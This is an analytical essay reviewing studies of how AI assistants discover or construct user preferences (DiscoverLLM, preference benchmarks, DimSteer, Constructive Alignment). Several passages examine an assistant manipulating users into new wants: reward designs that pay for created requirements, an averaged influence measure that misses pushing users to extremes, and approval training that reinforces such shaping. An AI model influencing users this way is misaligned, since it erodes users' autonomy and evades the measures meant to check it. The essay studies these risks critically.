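| Version | Intents discovered | Intents satisfied in the final text | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2% | 30.4% | 3,410 |
| Original model, told to help users explore | 39.0% | 30.8% | 3,010 |
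| Best DiscoverLLM version | 45.2% | 33.7% | 2,050 |

The first column leaves out intents that either every model or no model brought out. The gains varied by task. In technical writing, the best version of Llama-3.1-8B, the other model, discovered no more than the original did. The overall advantage persisted when different language models played the user.

Llama performed worse when told to help users explore, mainly because it then asked clarifying questions that the simulator's rules stopped the simulated users from answering. This is weak evidence about people, since a real writer who is asked "What tone do you want?" may work out an answer while thinking about the question.

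The researchers also recruited 75 people online to each write a story, poem or personal essay with one of the three versions of Qwen. In the DiscoverLLM group, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with added instructions. If the groups were equal in size, those figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so DiscoverLLM led the original model by one person on this measure. Its users gave their finished texts higher ratings on average and were satisfied with the interaction by the third turn, earlier than the other groups.

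Some participants wrote that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". They may have been right, but someone who had adopted the model's suggestion and come to see it as her own would say the same. The participants' opening requests are the only record of what they wanted beforehand.

Kim and colleagues also checked their assumption that people keep an intent once they have discovered it. They found a "genuine preference reversal" in only 4 of the 75 conversations. They use the term for a change of mind during the conversation, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, not for a disagreement between two ways of asking. The sessions averaged about 15 minutes. The students who priced annoying noises showed that a constructed preference can easily last that long, so the low count doesn't indicate that people had these intents before they started.

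### The same reward without a tree

Kim and colleagues write that they "model discovery rather than construction", so their assistant can only bring out possibilities the user is already disposed towards. They acknowledge that real users may start with no direction and construct their intents entirely through the interaction, which would give the assistant more influence over the result.

The tree matters because it limits what the assistant can earn. Over a whole conversation, the points for discovery add up to

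|I_T| − |I₀| ≤ |V| − |I₀|,

where I_T is what the user has discovered by the end and V is the set of all intents in her trees. If she has 27 intents and starts with three, the assistant can earn at most 24 points, however persuasive it is. It earns nothing for making her want something that isn't in a tree.

Real users come without a visible tree. Suppose a developer kept the reward but counted every new requirement that a user states. The manager's assistant could then score as follows:

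| What the assistant does | Points if her hidden tree contains only "risks first" | Points if every new requirement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the risks first, and she asks to keep it | 1 | 1 |
| Puts the budget last, and she comes to want that | 0 | 1 |
| Adds colour codes, a chart and a weekly ranking, and she comes to want all three | 0 | 3 |
| Changes nothing, and she is content | 0 | 0 |

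The reward now gives the assistant an incentive to influence her, since it scores highest by giving her three new wants, even if she was content without them. Counting only requirements she still has a month later would exclude passing enthusiasms but still reward lasting wants that the assistant created.

Nobody has shown that DiscoverLLM creates new wants in its users. It was trained only on simulated users whose wants were already set out in a tree, so it was never rewarded for creating a want outside that tree. However, the trained models have learned to offer options when a request is vague, and they will do this whether or not a person already has such wants.

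### Benchmarks with preset answers

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants can discover preferences a user hasn't stated. A simulated user has up to three hidden preferences, and the assistant may ask one question per turn for ten turns. After each turn, a judge model checks whether the assistant's answer satisfies all of them. Four models, all now old, succeeded in 32% to 98% of cases, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. With three preferences, they succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% on shopping.

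The researchers compare the task to Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and another has to guess it. The physicist John Wheeler used to describe a version in which the other players had secretly agreed not to choose a word and only had to keep their answers consistent with one another. He still arrived at a word, but different questions would have led him to a different one. An assistant's questions similarly affect the outcome when its user is constructing her preferences, but the benchmark tests only the ordinary game, in which the answer is fixed beforehand.

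Even so, something like Wheeler's version appears in one of its transcripts. A simulated user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. When GPT-4o-mini asks about cuisine, the user reports liking Indian, Italian and Chinese food. When Qwen2.5-7B asks about cuisine and then about regions of India, the user becomes curious about the food of Maharashtra. These answers were not on the hidden list, so the language model playing the user seems to have made them up in response to the questions. A real traveller might also make up a preference when asked and then be disappointed by an Italian restaurant, but the judge checks only the preference about spicy food.

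In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) studied users who change their requests. They took problems with known answers, made each one the user's final request, and worked backwards to write the earlier turns. For example, a user whose final request is for a restaurant in Brooklyn might first ask for one in New York. The user might also leave out a detail at first, or start with a related task and then switch.

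After six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Switching tasks reduced accuracy the most. Two switches alone lowered it to 87.5%, while two revised details lowered it only to 97.0%. Accuracy fell partly because the model failed to track the current request. In a test with database queries and task switches, restating the full request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when given the whole request at once.

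An assistant needs this skill whether stated requirements reveal existing preferences or create new ones. If the manager replaces "put the risks first" with "put the budget first", the next report should follow the newer instruction. But the benchmark can't show whether the assistant caused the change, because the user would have made it anyway.

| Simulated user | Fixed from the start | Hidden from the assistant | What the assistant's replies can change |
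|---|---|---|---|
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | A list of preferences | The list | How much of the list comes out |
| Tack and colleagues | The final request and the changes leading to it | Everything the user has not yet said | Nothing about what she finally wants |
| Kim and colleagues | Trees of possible intents | The trees | Which intents she discovers, and when |

By the counterfactual test, none of these benchmarks can show that a preference is constructed, because the researchers fixed the scored preferences before choosing the assistant. This was reasonable, since a program can then grade the assistant against a preset answer. If the user's preferences depended on the assistant's replies, there would be no single answer to grade against. Researchers could still measure how much similar users' preferences differ after they use different assistants, but they would be measuring influence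 rather than success.

### Writers who saw the options first

A study with real users comes closer to observing a preference as it appears. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that generates 30 drafts from the same prompt, finds up to three main ways in which the model's internal activity varies between them, and turns each into a labelled slider. Sixteen people revised texts with the sliders and by typing instructions. Before they saw the sliders for a text, they stated in a sentence or two what they intended to change.

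All 16 participants agreed that the sliders controlled things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. Their earlier statements help to distinguish existing preferences from new ones. One participant had wanted a workplace message to have "more seriousness" and recognised the slider marked Formality as "what I meant", so the slider seems to have named a preference they already had. Another had wanted a description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and then liked a slider marked Dissonance. "I couldn't think of how to describe it nor did I know to", the participant said. They already had the general wish, but perhaps not the specific one. A third had been "a little confused as to what to ask" before picking Vividness and Sensory, and may have formed the preference on the spot.

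These statements are better evidence than people's memories of what they had wanted. But all the participants saw the same sliders for the four texts that everyone revised, so we can't tell whether different sliders would have produced different wants. The sliders also depended on how one small model's drafts varied. If the drafts had varied in humour instead of formality, participants would have seen a humour slider. Participants also used the slider for a change before judging whether they would have thought of that change themselves, so hindsight could have affected their answers in either direction.

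### Preferences as a changing state

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that people construct preferences through interaction. They think AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, so designers should govern that influence as well as trying to satisfy the preferences people have now. In their model, each step t has five parts:

- xₜ is the state of the world.
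- θₜ is the person's preferences, in layers that run from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values.
- bₜ is what she believes about the world.
- aₜ is what the system does.
- mₜ is how the interface presents options or asks questions.

Together these determine the probabilities of what comes next:

P(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

Unlike the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, this model separates beliefs from preferences. The manager's belief about what her director reads is part of b, and her preference for a layout is part of θ. The model also separates the system's choices from its designers' choices, such as whether the system shows her one layout or three.

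The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and it must do so within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement** requires that, looking back at the end, she does not wish things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast her preferences move away from where a baseline policy would have left them.
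- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the system to increase the expected factual error in the beliefs behind her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, how much change to allow and which baseline to use. They think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that formats one weekly report could use a simpler model than a chatbot that someone confides in every day.

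### Can a created preference endorse itself?

Reflective endorsement looks like the natural safeguard, since it asks the person herself. The condition is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

τ is the whole history of the interaction, θ_T is the user's preferences at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied she is with that history compared with others that were readily available. But the system helped produce θ_T. For example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If the system turns him into a believer, he won't regret it afterward, and if it leaves him alone, he won't regret that either. Both histories satisfy the condition, although each version of Bob would reject the other's history.

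Epistemic integrity would protect Bob because the theories are false. But it would not help a manager whose assistant had trained her to want her reports reordered every week, because she could want that without believing anything false.

Inner coherence could even work against the user. If a new want conflicts with an old value, the system can reduce the conflict by weakening either one. In their main example, Kanwal and Tran would revise the practical goal to fit the deeper commitment. But some of their suggested measures are symmetric and record only how far apart the layers are, so a system could satisfy the constraint by weakening the value instead.

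Bounded influence is the best repair, because it compares her with the person she would have become under the baseline policy. Believing Bob is a long way from that person, however content he is. The proposed measure has a hole in it, though. It is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

the distance between her average preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline π₀. Put the manager's preference between layouts on a scale from −1 (progress first) to 1 (risks first), and suppose the baseline would leave her at 0. An assistant that is equally likely to push her to −1 or to 1 also has an average of 0, so it counts as having no influence, although it is certain to give her a strong preference that she would not otherwise have had. Armstrong and colleagues found the same hole in "unriggable" learning. Comparing the full range of outcomes, rather than the averages, would close it.

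The choice of baseline is a harder problem. If the baseline is a rival assistant that creates the same wants, the measured influence is zero. Kanwal and Tran say the baseline should depend on the context, and suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. A manager who has no view about layouts also has no clear place on the scale, since 0 would mean that she finds them equally good.

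Empowerment would make a preference the assistant created easier to abandon, for instance by keeping the old layout one click away, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from creating one. With a sensible baseline and tight limits, the constraints together would rule out what happened to Bob. They would not settle whether a modest new preference is an improvement, and Kanwal and Tran accept that this depends on further value judgements. Asking the manager which changes in herself she would welcome, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, would work best at the start, before the assistant has influenced her answer, though that answer might be vague.

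### What the manager's assistant should do

The manager's assistant could respond to "put the risks first" in several ways, and the best version of each depends on whether she already had the preference:

| Design choice | If she already had the preference | If she is still forming it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer what she wants | Use evidence from before the first report, such as what she asked about in old emails, and have her confirm it | Use a plain default and say that it is one | A wrong guess may become her preference, while too much caution means needless questions |
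| Show contrasting options | One pair that differs only in where the risks come | Several layouts that differ in various ways, in varying order | Too many options tire someone who knows what she wants, and too few decide for someone who doesn't |
| Record who proposed it | Useful if she later disputes a change | Needed to see what the assistant contributed | A missing record is hard to reconstruct, while a crude one may credit the wrong side |
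| Treat it as tentative | Make it a standing rule | Apply it to the next report and keep it easy to undo | She has to repeat a firm request, or a passing idea becomes permanent |
| Ask again later | Only when her circumstances change | After some weeks, without reminding her of her answer | Needless checks annoy her, while no checks preserve a want she has lost |

In the DiscoverLLM study, some participants found the trained model's options "overwhelming". Users of the original model with added instructions felt that it "wasted time" before starting, and users of the unmodified model complained that it repeated itself and made only minor changes.

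Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers and found that the user and the system usually shaped the request together, but that systems seldom recorded who had contributed what, though they don't count how many did. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks whether the user or the system wrote each part of an idea. Keeping such a record has little downside, whether stated requirements reveal existing preferences or create new ones.

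A record is a more reliable guide to where an idea came from than people's memories. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants developed ideas with or without AI and later had to identify the source of each idea and each elaboration. When AI had supplied only the idea, the odds of correctly attributing the elaboration were 65% lower than when people had done everything themselves. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

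The record should include what the manager had seen before she made the request, as well as who spoke first. She was the first to mention the order of the report, so a simple log would attribute the idea to her alone, even if it came from the assistant's layout. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) has a category for this kind of indirect influence, in which one side supplies a draft and the other notices something missing and states a new requirement. A useful entry would be "Manager's request, after two reports that ended with the risks. No other layout shown. No reason given." This still doesn't show whether she already had the preference, but a reader could use it to work out what to ask her.

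Systems are even worse at recording how firmly someone wants something. Ram and colleagues report that almost none of them distinguish a tentative preference from a settled one, and that they act on whatever the user says. How committed a user is to a request is separate from how confident the system is about what she means. The assistant can be confident that "first" means the top of the page while the manager is only trying out the idea. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system show a preview when it is confident but the user's commitment is weak, and carry out the request when her commitment is strong.

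Whether to check again depends on the expected loss from not checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes, there is a 20% chance the manager will lose interest in the new layout, and an unwanted layout wastes a minute of each reader's time a week for 20 weeks. If she is the only reader, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes, so the check isn't worth making. If the company is about to make her layout the standard for 30 managers, and they would lose interest when she did, the expected loss is 120 minutes, so the check is worth making.

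That calculation uses only the chance that her preference will last, not where it came from. The origin matters more if the assistant suggested the layout, or if its developer trains it on her approval. She might then keep approving for years because the assistant had taught her to, and each approval would train it to teach the next manager the same way.
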